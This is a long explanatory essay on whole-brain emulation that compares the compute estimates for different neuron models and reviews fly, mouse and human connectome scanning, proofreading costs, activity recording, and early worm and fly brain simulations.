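The computing rate a brain model needs to run in real time depends heavily on the type of neuron in it, as the rough totals of 10^14 to 10^21 FLOP/s showed. A longer list of operation counts per neuron, which Sandberg and Bostrom took from Izhikevich, shows where the differences arise. The table multiplies each count by 1,000 to get operations per second, and then by 8.6 × 10^10 neurons. The same counts will matter for estimating the computation needed to simulate evolution.

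| Neuron model | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Whole brain (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 5 | 4 × 10^14 |
| Izhikevich | 13 | 1 × 10^15 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | 1,200 | 1 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 5 compartments | 6,000 | 5 × 10^17 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 1,000 compartments | 1.2 million | 1 × 10^20 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley, 10,000 compartments | 12 million | 1 × 10^21 |

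A compartment is a piece of a neuron small enough for the voltage to be roughly the same throughout. Most of a neuron's inputs arrive on its dendrites, which are branching fibres, and a model with many compartments can represent different voltages on different branches. Simulating each compartment takes roughly as much computation as simulating a whole neuron modelled as a single compartment.

Sandberg and Bostrom's figures for the most detailed of these models are not quite consistent. In an appendix, they give 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons with 10,000 compartments each. This seems to be the number of operations per millisecond instead of per second, so it should be a thousand times higher. Their figure for level 5, 10^22, is about ten times the last row above because they count 1,000 operations per tenth of a millisecond rather than per millisecond.

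The operation counts for the simplest neuron models leave out the synapses. Izhikevich included only the operations needed to update the cell body, taking the total current flowing into it as given. To calculate that current, a computer must also process the signals arriving at perhaps 10,000 synapses per neuron.

How much this adds depends on how the synapses behave. If the average neuron fires once a second, each neuron receives 10,000 signals a second. If the computer only adds a fixed number to the voltage when a signal arrives, it performs about one operation per signal, or 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This roughly doubles the computation needed for a brain made of Izhikevich neurons. If each synapse instead has a changing internal state, and the computer spends 10 operations on every synapse every millisecond, the total is about 10^19 FLOP/s, of which the neurons themselves account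 for about a ten-thousandth.

Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the main computing load grows with the number of synapses or, in models that divide each neuron into many compartments, with the number of compartments. A model with 10,000 compartments per neuron has about one for each synapse, so its computing load already includes much of the computation for synapses.

### Carlsmith's estimate

In a report for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith asked how much computing power would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate the answer.

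The most common approach is to count the signals passing through synapses and assign a number of operations to each. For instance, Carlsmith cites the physicist Max Tegmark, who multiplied about 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one spike per second to get 10^15. Such estimates range from about 10^12 to 10^17 operations per second. Carlsmith points out that they share the same basic reasoning and differ mainly in their figures for synapses and firing rates. Their rough agreement therefore adds little support, since an error in that reasoning would make all of them wrong.

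Another method is to find a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scale up. In 1988, Moravec estimated that 10^9 calculations per second could do the retina's work, and extrapolated to 10^14 for the whole brain. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical of the brain. He only briefly discusses a method based on how fast the brain moves information.

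Carlsmith's remaining method uses the brain's energy supply. According to Landauer's principle, any irreversible operation, such as erasing a bit of information, uses a minimum amount of energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which limits it to around 10^22 such operations per second. If this argument is right, a model that performs far more operations per second, such as one that tracks every molecule, does much computation that the brain's abilities do not depend on. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that those abilities require more than this limit, though he does not regard the argument as airtight. Even if it is right, a modeller cannot use it to decide which details to leave out.

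Carlsmith considers 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s a plausible range for how much computing power would be enough. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed. He stresses that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that the experts he consulted may have been unusually sympathetic to low figures.

A later, much more informal estimate is also at the low end. In a comment under the online essay *Brain Efficiency*, its author claimed that about 1,000 graphics processors, the chips used for most AI work, were already roughly powerful enough to run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized artificial neural network, or about one chip per copy. The author added that what was missing was knowledge of the brain's algorithms, which emulation is supposed to do without.

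### Evidence for finer detail

The simplest neuron models add up all their inputs in one place. Sandberg and Bostrom already ranked the discovery that dendrites do more than this among the most important in recent computational neuroscience. When several neighbouring synapses are active together, a dendrite can produce a local electrical spike, making the branch's response larger than the sum of its inputs. Parts of a single neuron can then act like a small artificial neural network.

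An idealised example shows why no choice of synapse strengths can make up for the missing branches. Suppose a neuron has inputs A and B on one branch, and C and D on another. Each branch sends a strong signal to the cell body only if both its inputs are active. The neuron therefore fires in response to A with B or C with D, but not A with C or B with D. A model neuron that simply adds its inputs would need strengths w and a threshold T such that:

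w_A + w_B > T and w_C + w_D > T

w_A + w_C < T and w_B + w_D < T

Adding the two inequalities in the first line shows that the four strengths together must exceed 2T. Adding the two in the second line shows that they must be less than 2T. These can't both be true, so no such model exists.

A model with a separate compartment for each branch can reproduce this example, and it takes only a few times more computation. Computation in dendrites is therefore a good argument against the simplest models, but not necessarily for 10,000 compartments. Zanichelli and colleagues report that two to five compartments are thought to be enough in many situations, though they cite Carlsmith for this, so it isn't an independent finding. Sandberg and Bostrom mention a review which concluded that models with few compartments could handle most neural computations known to be biologically important, except possibly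 some in dendrites.

Neuroscientists cannot easily settle by experiment how much biological detail an emulation needs. Carlsmith explains that they cannot record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once. They therefore don't know what input patterns a neuron receives in a living brain, and cannot easily check whether a simplified model responds to them correctly.

Chemical signals raise a different problem, because a wiring map does not show where they go. Some neuromodulators spread through the fluid between cells. Simulations suggest that dopamine from a single release can be detectable 20 micrometres away, and nitric oxide, a gas, can travel five to ten times as far. Neuromodulators affect mood, learning and perception, and can switch a network between firing patterns. Neurons also release more than a hundred kinds of neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules that carry signals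 in many ways.

Sandberg and Bostrom rate adding unknown neuromodulators to an emulation as a minor problem. The added computation probably is minor, since many of these signals are slow and spread out, and a coarse grid can represent the ones that travel quickly and far. Finding out in the laboratory what each substance does to each type of neuron is much harder, and Sandberg and Bostrom call this a sizeable challenge. Zanichelli and colleagues report that by 2025 researchers had reliable fluorescent sensors for only about 12 to 15 neuromodulators and neuropeptides, and that most brain models still left neuromodulation out.

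Waves of calcium spread through networks of glial cells, which can excite or inhibit nearby neurons. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that emulating glia in full detail would increase memory requirements at least tenfold. That may be too high, because Carlsmith cites a count of about 85 billion non-neuronal cells in the brain, roughly one for each neuron. Calcium signals in glia last for seconds, so a computer could update them far less often than neurons.

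Emulating memory may require detail at the level of genes. A neuron has to switch genes on and off to make a lasting change in a synapse's strength, and in 2008 nobody knew whether a model could capture every form of learning without simulating this. A useful emulation must be able to learn. Sandberg and Bostrom say that an emulated person whose synapses could not change would be severely confused and unable to form lasting new memories.

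Including genes need not take as much computation as the table of levels suggests. The figure for level 7 assumes that the computer updates a thousand proteins and other molecules in every compartment 10,000 times a second, but gene activity changes over minutes or hours. If an emulation tracked 1,000 gene-related quantities in each neuron and performed 1,000 operations on each quantity once a minute, this would take about 10^15 FLOP/s, no more than the Izhikevich neurons. Much more computation would be needed if fast events involving individual proteins also mattered, because then the computer could not use long time steps.

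The amount of detail needed also depends on how long the emulation has to run. Some parts of the brain grow new neurons in adulthood, but this takes more than a week, so Sandberg and Bostrom think an emulation meant to run for a few days could probably leave it out. An emulation meant to run for years would have to include it, along with the slow growth and loss of dendrites and synapses.

### Evidence for coarser detail

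Brains work even though their parts are unreliable. A spike that reaches a synapse does not always trigger the release of neurotransmitter, and the chemical reactions inside a synapse can involve so few molecules that chance has a large effect on them. Brains can recognise faces despite this randomness, so recognition probably does not depend on the exact position of every molecule.

Koene told Muehlhauser that the brain "goes to a lot of trouble to make itself more predictable". For example, neurons often fire in bursts instead of single spikes, and groups of neurons carry the same signal, so the failure of one neuron does little harm. These arrangements resemble the thresholds in a computer chip, which stop small errors from growing. But the resemblance is imperfect. Carlsmith mentions recent evidence that what happens inside a neuron can affect its signals in ways besides determining whether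 it fires.

A brain that tolerates random noise might not tolerate systematic errors. Suppose a neuron adds up 100 equal inputs, and a model gets the strength of each one wrong by about 10% in a random direction. The errors mostly cancel, and the total is wrong by only about 1%. But if the model makes every synapse 10% too strong, the total is 10% too high. An emulation that uses a slightly wrong rule for estimating synapse strengths from images could repeat the same error at billions of synapses.

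Timing sets another limit on simplification. Some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of the two neurons they connect fired first, with a precision of less than 5 milliseconds. A model that records only neurons' average firing rates would miss this. Sandberg and Bostrom thought there was incomplete evidence that exact timing is essential, but considered it prudent to assume that an emulation would need a time resolution finer than about a millisecond.

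There is more direct evidence for simplification at the synapse. About 200 chemical substances take part in changing a synapse's strength, but Sandberg and Bostrom report that many of them may perform the same few basic functions. They thought it very likely that a model with a handful of changing quantities per synapse would cover most of what researchers had observed. More recently, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex and then examined the same tissue with an electron microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength, so for these synapses a model could use size in place of much of the chemical detail. However, the result comes from one area of the mouse brain, and knowing a synapse's present strength is not enough to predict how it will change with experience.

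Experts often disagree about this evidence because they start from different assumptions. Carlsmith found that some start with a simple model that has had some success and ask for proof that it needs more detail, while others start with the full complexity of the cell and ask for proof that a detail can be left out. Because there is so little decisive evidence, whichever side has to provide the proof tends to lose. Carlsmith adds that a cautious rule for doing neuroscience is not necessarily the best one for predicting how the science will turn out. It is reasonable to predict that a coarse model will probably be enough, though a team building an emulation would still have to show that it was.

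### Copying a person and matching human ability

Copying a particular person may require finer detail than achieving human-level ability. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual brain would require at least level 4, and other workshop participants said at least level 5. A level 3 model represents the average activity of groups of neurons, so it loses the differences between one neuron's synapses and its neighbour's, which may include much of what a person remembers.

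An error that stops an emulation from reproducing a particular person may not impair its abilities. An emulation that lost the original's memories but could learn new facts and skills might still succeed as a species-generic emulation, which works like a normal human brain without matching any individual's. It would still need the correct learning rules, and those may depend on molecular processes that a coarse model omits.

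Computer memory also matters more for copying a particular brain than for simulating a generic one. In 2005, Izhikevich ran a simulation with as many neurons as a human brain. He could not store all their connections, so the program regenerated them each time they were used. Sandberg and Bostrom note that this method is ill suited to emulation, because a real person's connections have to be scanned and stored.

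Simulating a brain in enough detail to capture someone's personality may take far more computation than reproducing the brain's functions. Carlsmith reviews estimates of both by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kurzweil extrapolated from models of particular regions to estimate that reproducing the brain's functions would take 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second. He allowed up to 10^19 for a simulation that captures personality, including 1,000 calculations for each signal through a synapse to cover interactions in the dendrites.

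Carlsmith's estimate belongs with the lower of these figures. He excludes personal identity from his question, and a system could meet his standard by performing the same tasks as a brain, even if it worked differently. His 10^15 FLOP/s is therefore not an estimate of the compute needed to run a brain emulation. It assumes that somebody already has efficient software for human-level thought, which he warns may be very hard to create. The builders of an emulation hope to get their software from a scan instead. Until they know which details of the scanned brain they can ignore, they will have to model many that they don't need.

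## Scanning brains and running large simulations

An emulation project must scan a brain before it can model it. Researchers first soak the dead animal's brain in chemicals that preserve its structure, and stain it. They then slice and image the brain, trace its neurons to produce a connectome, and label the synapses and cell types. Several teams have now done all of this for a fruit fly, so there are real figures for the work involved.

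### From tissue to images

The two largest fly maps were made with different cutting methods. Bates, Phelps and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, cut the brain and nerve cord of a female fly into 7,010 slices about 45 nanometres thick, collected them on a film-coated tape, and photographed each one with an electron microscope. Each pixel covers 4 by 4 nanometres of tissue.

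The team that mapped the male fly's nervous system scanned the surface of a block of tissue, shaved off a layer about a ten-thousandth as thick as a human hair, and scanned again. UKRI, the British public research funder, reports in *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* that the team first cut the nervous system into 66 pieces. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, the preprint of a paper that appeared in *Cell* in September 2026, report that seven microscopes ran for 13 months and produced an image of 160 trillion voxels (three-dimensional pixels), each a cube 8 nanometres across. The nervous system had a volume of only 0.082 cubic millimetres.

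Expansion microscopy enlarges brain tissue so that researchers can image it with a light microscope instead of an electron microscope. They infuse the tissue with a polymer similar to the absorbent material in nappies, which swells and pulls the tissue apart evenly. A light microscope cannot separate details much closer than 200 nanometres, but if the tissue has swollen to 20 times its original width, that distance corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that researchers have reached about 20 nanometres in mouse cortex, which is enough to trace neurons. Unlike electron microscopes, light microscopes also capture colour, so researchers can attach fluorescent labels to particular proteins. X-ray microscopes are another alternative and can image much thicker pieces of tissue, so researchers need to make fewer cuts, but so far they have resolved individual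 synapses only under specialised laboratory conditions.

### Tracing and proofreading

Software traces a neuron by identifying which voxels belong to the same cell. A flood-filling network, the type of program used on the male fly, starts from a single voxel and spreads outwards to all the voxels it classifies as part of the same cell. It sometimes splits one neuron into several pieces or merges two neurons into one. A single merge can add thousands of false connections to a map, so people have to check the results.

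Schons (2026), project lead of the State of Brain Emulation report, writes in *Building Brains on a Computer* that checking a fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes. At that rate, checking 160,000 neurons would take 53,000 to 80,000 hours, or 27 to 40 years of full-time work. The reported figures are close to this. Bates and colleagues needed 155 proofreaders and 38.6 person-years, and Berg and colleagues estimate 44 person-years.

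A mouse neuron is much larger and has more branches, and Schons says that checking one can take 40 hours or more. At 40 hours each, checking all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take about 1.4 million person-years.

Other programs detect the synapses, and they also make mistakes. In the male fly, about 82% of the synaptic sites the software detected were real, and it found about 81% of the real ones. It linked 46 million sites that send signals to 312 million sites that receive them. But many of the receiving sites are on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a neuron, so both ends belong to a proofread neuron in only 40.1% of the links. That is about 125 million links, which appears to be the source of the 124 or 125 million connections usually quoted for this map. The equivalent percentage for the female brain and cord is 18%.

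Even a "complete" connectome lacks most of the individual synapses. This matters less if the losses fall evenly, because a strong connection between two neurons consists of many synapses and will still look strong when more than half are missing. Bates and colleagues compared the relative number of synapses between pairs of cell types in their map and in earlier ones, and found close agreement. That is good evidence that the maps capture the typical wiring of a fly, but weaker evidence that they capture what is peculiar to one fly, which an emulation of that individual would need.

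Finally, researchers sort the neurons into types by shape and connections. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from MRC LMB, the Cambridge laboratory that co-led the project, reports 11,710 types for 166,700 neurons, or about 14 neurons per type. Berg and colleagues matched 97.5% of the neurons to a type in an earlier map. If neurons of the same type follow the same rules, modellers can apply what they learn about a type in one fly to another fly, and they need one model per type instead of one per neuron.

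### The maps so far

| Map | Year | Neurons | Human work | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 1986 | About 300 | 15 years for the whole project | Complete |
| Female fly brain (FlyWire) | 2024 | About 140,000 | Five years for the whole project | Complete |
| Human cortex, 1 mm³ | 2024 | About 16,000 | | 104 neurons fully proofread |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | 2025 | About 120,000 | | A small fraction proofread |
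| Female fly brain and nerve cord | June 2026 | About 160,000 | 38.6 person-years | Mostly proofread |
| Male fly brain and nerve cord | September 2026 | 166,700 | 44 person-years | Complete |
| Larval zebrafish brain | 2026 (draft) | About 140,000 | About 35 person-years planned | Proofreading under way |

The 1986 worm map lists about 5,000 chemical synapses. Its makers tried to trace the neurons with a computer that had 64 kilobytes of memory, but found it inadequate and traced them on printed photographs with coloured pens instead. They also combined images from five animals. Zanichelli and colleagues note that 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex, so the map does not match any individual worm.

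Each fly map comes from one animal, but even these maps are not all complete. The female brain-and-cord map is missing about 9,390 neurons because the imaged tissue did not include the lamina, an outer part of the visual system.

The mouse sample has fewer neurons than a fly's brain but 523 million automatically detected synapses. It makes up about 0.2% of the mouse brain, and current projects aim for samples ten times larger. According to Google Research's *Open datasets*, the human sample contains 150 million synapses, and its images and annotations occupy 1.4 petabytes (1,400 terabytes). The human sample is less than a millionth of a human brain.

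The zebrafish map would be the first of a whole vertebrate brain. A Google Research page calls it complete but also describes the 2026 version as a draft. Janelia, the American institute leading the proofreading, says on its page *Fish Fire&Wire* that the work is unfinished.

### Scanning 1.4 litres

A human brain has a volume of about 1.4 litres, or 1.4 × 10^24 cubic nanometres. Suppose a scanner recorded it in voxels of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, slightly coarser than those of the female brain-and-cord map. Each voxel would have a volume of 1,250 cubic nanometres, so the scan would contain:

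1.4 × 10^24 ÷ 1,250 ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 voxels

This is seven million times as many voxels as in the male fly scan. At one byte per voxel, the images would take up 1.1 zettabytes, enough to fill 55 million 20-terabyte hard drives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate 2 to 2.8 zettabytes for a scan with cubic voxels 10 nanometres across. At the human cortex sample's 1.4 petabytes per cubic millimetre, a whole brain of 1.4 million cubic millimetres would also take about 2 zettabytes.

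Zanichelli and colleagues mention recent compression methods that shrink such images by a factor of up to 128, which would reduce 1.1 zettabytes to about 9 exabytes, or some 430,000 drives. A project could also trace one block of tissue at a time, save the neurons and synapses, and delete the images. Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for a model with every neuron and synapse was 8,000 terabytes, less than 1/100,000 of the raw scan. But if some unrecorded feature of the synapses later turned out to matter, nobody could measure it, because both the images and the brain would be gone.

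Imaging time is harder to reduce. At the rate of the male fly project, one microscope would take about 130 million years to image a human brain. Faster electron microscopes exist, and in a 2023 report on mapping the mouse brain, the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, assumed that 20 of them could image the whole brain in five years. That is 100 microscope-years for about 500 cubic millimetres. A human brain is about 2,800 times larger, so it would need 280,000 microscope-years, or 10,000 microscopes working for 28 years. This is physically possible, but the time and number of microscopes required are a reason to hope that expansion or X-ray methods succeed.

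### What a map costs

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the 1986 worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, and that recent zebrafish projects cost about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons cost more to map than those of small animals, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per neuron in rodents. He calculates that to map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the total cost would have to fall to about $10 per neuron for a mouse and one cent for a human.

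The Wellcome report, as Schons summarises it, estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million and that human proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. The whole project could take 17 years. The higher proofreading estimate is equivalent to $300 per neuron, and Schons's figure of $1,000 per neuron would raise the bill to $70 billion. On any of these figures, proofreading accounts for more than 95% of the total cost, so a mouse map becomes affordable only if software takes over most of the proofreading.

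Google's tracing system PATHFINDER, released in 2025, is an attempt to do this. Its developers trained a neural network on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, to teach it how real neurons branch and curve. For each possible join between two fragments, the network scores how much the result looks like a real neuron, and the system rejects implausible joins. Schons says that this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80. Applying that factor to Wellcome's estimate would reduce the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

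E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is making neurons easier to tell apart. It delivers genes for different combinations of proteins into brain tissue, giving each neuron its own "barcode" that coloured antibodies reveal under a light microscope. Software can then match separated pieces of a neuron by their colours, even if it cannot follow the fibre between them.

Schons thinks that expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, although elsewhere in the same essay he puts the cost of a first mouse map in the low hundreds of millions. Either figure would be a huge reduction from 2023, but both are projections. Researchers have shown high expansion, fast imaging of whole mouse brains and barcoding in separate experiments, and the fast imaging was at a lower resolution. Januszewski and Jain, whose team develops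 PATHFINDER, wrote in September 2026 that mapping a fly brain still required years of human effort. The American government is also more cautious. Its programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

Even with PATHFINDER, proofreading a human brain would take too much human work. Schons gives its speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue per hour. If that means an hour of a proofreader's time, a human brain would take 21 billion hours, or about ten million person-years. Software would have to eliminate nearly all of that remaining work.

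The report's three-page summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), projects that the cost per neuron will fall towards $1 by 2030. At $1 per neuron, a human map would cost $86 billion. The projection looks optimistic, because the cost took about four decades to fall by a factor of 165 and would have to fall by a further factor of 100 in about five years, on larger and more complicated neurons. Schons guesses that a first convincing human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s for tens of billions of dollars, but he allows for another 20 to 50 years. He doubts that progress in AI will shorten this much, because many of the steps involve handling tissue and can't go faster than the chemistry allows.

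These sums are large, but they support the claim that scanning is mainly a problem of scale and money. Every step already works on a fly, and researchers can see which steps must get cheaper and by how much. Fixed tissue also does not change, so a team can spend years scanning it or divide it among thousands of machines.

### What the scan leaves out

Electron microscope images do not directly show which neurotransmitter a synapse releases. Both fly teams trained neural networks to predict this from the images, and for most of the substances Bates and colleagues tested, the results largely agree with earlier predictions. These predictions help a modeller decide whether a connection excites or inhibits the next neuron.

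The images also show little about a neuron's receptors and ion channels. Gap junctions, which pass electric current directly between neurons, are often missing from the maps, even in worms. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that the brain-and-cord team plans to add information about neuropeptides to its map. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* reports that researchers have found mismatches between anatomical wiring and measured signal flow in both flies and worms.

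Molecular labels can fill some of these gaps. *A connectomic resource for neural cataloguing and circuit dissection* (Petkova and colleagues, 2025) describes a zebrafish larva in which genetic labels marked excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

The researchers photographed the labels with a light microscope, then scanned the same fish with an electron microscope. They matched labels to over 40,000 neurons, out of more than 180,000 cell bodies. Two labels are enough to separate excitation from inhibition, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need. Schons says it could be hundreds, which would make the scan much slower and more expensive.

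### Recording activity

Modellers need recordings of living brains as well as a scan, and recording has progressed more slowly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution. The best recordings cover about 80% of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half of the neurons in the worm.

Most of these recordings use calcium imaging. Researchers breed animals whose neurons make a protein that glows when the cell is active, and film the brain through a microscope. This can cover up to about a million neurons in a mouse, just over 1% of its brain. But the films usually have only 1 to 30 frames per second, too few to show individual spikes in many types of neuron. Electrodes detect spikes to the millisecond, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons, and inserting them damages tissue. Proteins that respond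 directly to voltage might eventually combine speed with coverage. In zebrafish, they have recently come close to recording tens of thousands of neurons at useful speeds, though only for short periods.

A small brain can still be hard to record. The worm has only 300 neurons, but its head swings and its body bends as it crawls, so software loses track of which cell is which. In one of the larger studies that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. They captured roughly 150 neurons in the head, at fewer than two frames per second.

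Recording every neuron in a mammal's brain is still a long way off. Recording a million mouse neurons at 20 frames per second gives 20 million measurements per second. Schons assumes that a full recording would need 200 measurements per second from every neuron, which is 14 billion per second for a mouse and 17.2 trillion for a human. Recording capacity would have to grow 700-fold for the mouse and 860,000-fold for the human. The report's summary gives a growth rate of about fivefold per decade since the 1980s. At that rate, reaching the required capacity would take about 40 years for the mouse and 85 for the human. Zanichelli and colleagues also estimate a hundredfold increase since 2008, which would cut those times to about 24 and 50 years. Both calculations assume that the trend can continue, but the researchers expect physical limits to hinder this growth, because light does not reach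 neurons deep in a large brain and filling a brain with electrodes would destroy it.

The zebrafish project therefore matters more for emulation than its size suggests. Before cutting up the fish, the researchers recorded over 70,000 of its neurons while it responded to simulated situations. That is about half of the neurons in the draft map, and each recording is matched to a cell whose connections are known or soon will be. Schons says the dataset has cost more than $10 million since 2019. With several more such datasets, researchers could measure how well wiring predicts activity in a vertebrate.

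### Simulations with billions of neurons

Schons reports that in 2024 a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors. The simulation covered about five minutes of brain activity and ran at 1/120 of real speed, so it would have taken around ten hours. The processors spent much of that time waiting for signals from one another, because each neuron needs input from many others that may be on different machines.

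No one has a wiring map of a human brain, so the team had to invent most of the connections between neurons. It made them consistent with an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, which shows the large bundles of fibres between regions but is too coarse to show individual cells. Each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, which Schons says is five to ten times too few.

The model therefore has the parts of a spiking neural network, level 4 in Sandberg and Bostrom's list, but wiring data from level 2, the level of brain regions. If pairs of neighbouring neurons throughout the model swapped connections, it would fit the MRI scan just as well, but swaps like this in a real brain could wipe out a memory or a skill. The simulation is useful for testing supercomputers and perhaps for studying activity across whole regions, but it cannot emulate the researcher's brain at the level of neurons, however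 many neurons it contains.

Mouse models have the same problem on a smaller scale. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from human brain simulation* (2026) describes a model of 230,000 neurons in the mouse visual cortex, about 0.3% of the mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues explain that researchers use algorithms to infer much of the connectivity in detailed cortical models of this kind, because complete measurements do not exist.

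Existing hardware could run a larger mouse model. Schons estimates that the whole mouse brain, with the simplest possible neurons, would run on about 20 graphics processors. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, one modern processor could do the arithmetic fast enough, but the model needs one to two terabytes of memory and the largest processors have 288 gigabytes. A human brain would need about 20,000 processors and would still lose time moving data between them. A simulation also needs the brain's connections, and nobody has measured them all for a mouse or a human. A fly model published in the same year as the Fudan simulation had about 600,000 times fewer neurons, but its builders took the wiring from a scan.

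## From wiring diagram to working model in worms and flies

If emulation needs no new theory, a team with a complete wiring map should be able to build a working model by measuring the parts and buying enough computers. Biologists have had a wiring map of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* since 1986. The worm has 302 neurons by the usual count, so a home computer can run a model of its whole nervous system, but forty years after the map appeared, nobody has a model that does everything the worm does.

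### Forty years with the worm's map

A living worm crawls forwards and backwards, follows chemicals towards food, seeks out a preferred temperature, sleeps, and learns to avoid smells it associates with harm. Zanichelli and colleagues describe several attempts to reproduce some of this behaviour. The best known is OpenWorm, a community project that started in 2011 and links a model of the nervous system to a simulated body. Its worm can do basic crawling, but it can't follow chemicals or temperatures, or learn. In the version its developers described in 2018, the neurons sent signals to the body but received no sensory signals back.

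OpenWorm's builders knew which neurons connected to which, but much less about how each one behaved. To find out, a researcher has to hold the worm still, cut through its tough outer layer, and record from one cell or at most a few. Researchers had done this for only a small share of the worm's types of ion channel, so OpenWorm borrowed values from related channels in other animals. Measurements of the strength, speed and duration of signals at each synapse were also patchy. A Japanese-led project had faced the same problem in 2005 and used machine learning to guess the missing values.

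BAAIWorm, a model that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds the missing feedback. Its worm senses a chemical and zigzags towards the source, and each movement changes what it senses next. The model includes only 136 neurons, less than half of the total, but represents them in detail, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than 2 micrometres long. The team checked five of the model neurons against recordings from real ones and assigned values to the rest based on their functions. A program then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled recordings from real worms. The match is close, but it is weak evidence that the individual synapses have the right values, because the team tuned the model to achieve it.

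Simeon and colleagues tried the opposite approach in 2024. They ignored ion channels and trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each worm's next moment of brain activity from the moments before. The predictions stayed accurate for roughly 20 steps of 0.7 seconds each. For the type of network that gained most from extra data, doubling the number of recordings cut the error by a factor of about 1.57. On that trend, going from 20 steps to 180, or about two minutes, would take nearly five doublings, or recordings from about 8,400 worms. The result would still be a simulation, not an emulation, because the networks don't contain the worm's own mechanisms.

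The worm is hard to model partly because its neurons also communicate outside the mapped connections. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often did not go where the anatomy suggested they would, apparently partly because of neuropeptides. Biologists have identified 461 peptide-receptor pairs in the worm, and some peptides act within seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no simulation of the worm accounts for neuropeptides.

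Worm neurons are also awkward to model because only a few of them are thought to fire spikes. In the others, the voltage rises and falls smoothly, and so does the signal they pass on. A modeller therefore can't replace a worm neuron with a simple threshold rule, though this simplification is more reasonable for a fly neuron.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned the FlyWire map of a female fly's brain into a working model with 127,400 neurons. All of them are identical integrate-and-fire neurons. They are also "leaky", which means that a neuron's voltage drifts back to its resting level when its inputs stop. The voltage v_i of neuron i follows two equations:

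dv_i/dt = (g_i − (v_i − V_rest)) / T

dg_i/dt = −g_i / τ

Here g_i is the combined effect of the neuron's recent inputs, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The voltage responds more slowly, with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. The resting voltage V_rest is −52 millivolts. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires a spike, returns to rest and does not respond to inputs for 2.2 milliseconds.

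When neuron j fires, the push on neuron i changes 1.8 milliseconds later by an amount w_ji:

w_ji = W × s_j × n_ji

Here n_ji is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i on the map, and the sign s_j is +1 if neuron j excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Shiu and colleagues took the signs from software predictions of each synapse's neurotransmitter. They treated a neuron as inhibitory if more than half of its output sites seemed to release GABA or glutamate, and as excitatory otherwise.

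W is the strength of a single synapse, and it is the same throughout the brain. It is the only number the team adjusted to make the model work, since the others came from the map, the neurotransmitter predictions, or earlier research. They adjusted it using a feeding reflex in which a hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it feeds through. A motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment of the proboscis. The team chose W so that MN9 fired at roughly 80% of its maximum rate when the sugar-sensing neurons fired 100 times a second, which gave a value of 0.275 millivolts.

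With these values, one spike passing through one synapse raises the next neuron's voltage by at most about 0.04 millivolts, and the voltage must rise by 7 millivolts for the neuron to fire. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses at once to make it fire, so a neuron usually fires only if several inputs reach it within a few milliseconds of one another.

In each experiment, the team made chosen sensory neurons in the model fire and recorded which other neurons became active. The model's neurons fire only when something drives them. Simulating one second of brain activity took about five minutes on one processor thread. The team did not train the model on any task.

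### Checking the predictions in living flies

Geneticists can breed flies in which a coloured light switches a particular type of neuron on or off. Shiu and colleagues used this method to test the model on 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region. The model predicted that switching on any one of 11 types would activate MN9, and 10 of them did make flies lift the proboscis. It predicted no effect for the other 95 types, but 4 of those also made flies lift the proboscis.

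The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types. Only 14 types had any effect, so predicting "no effect" every time would have been right for 92. Better evidence for the model is that it found 10 of the 14 with only one false alarm, while picking 11 types at random would find one or two.

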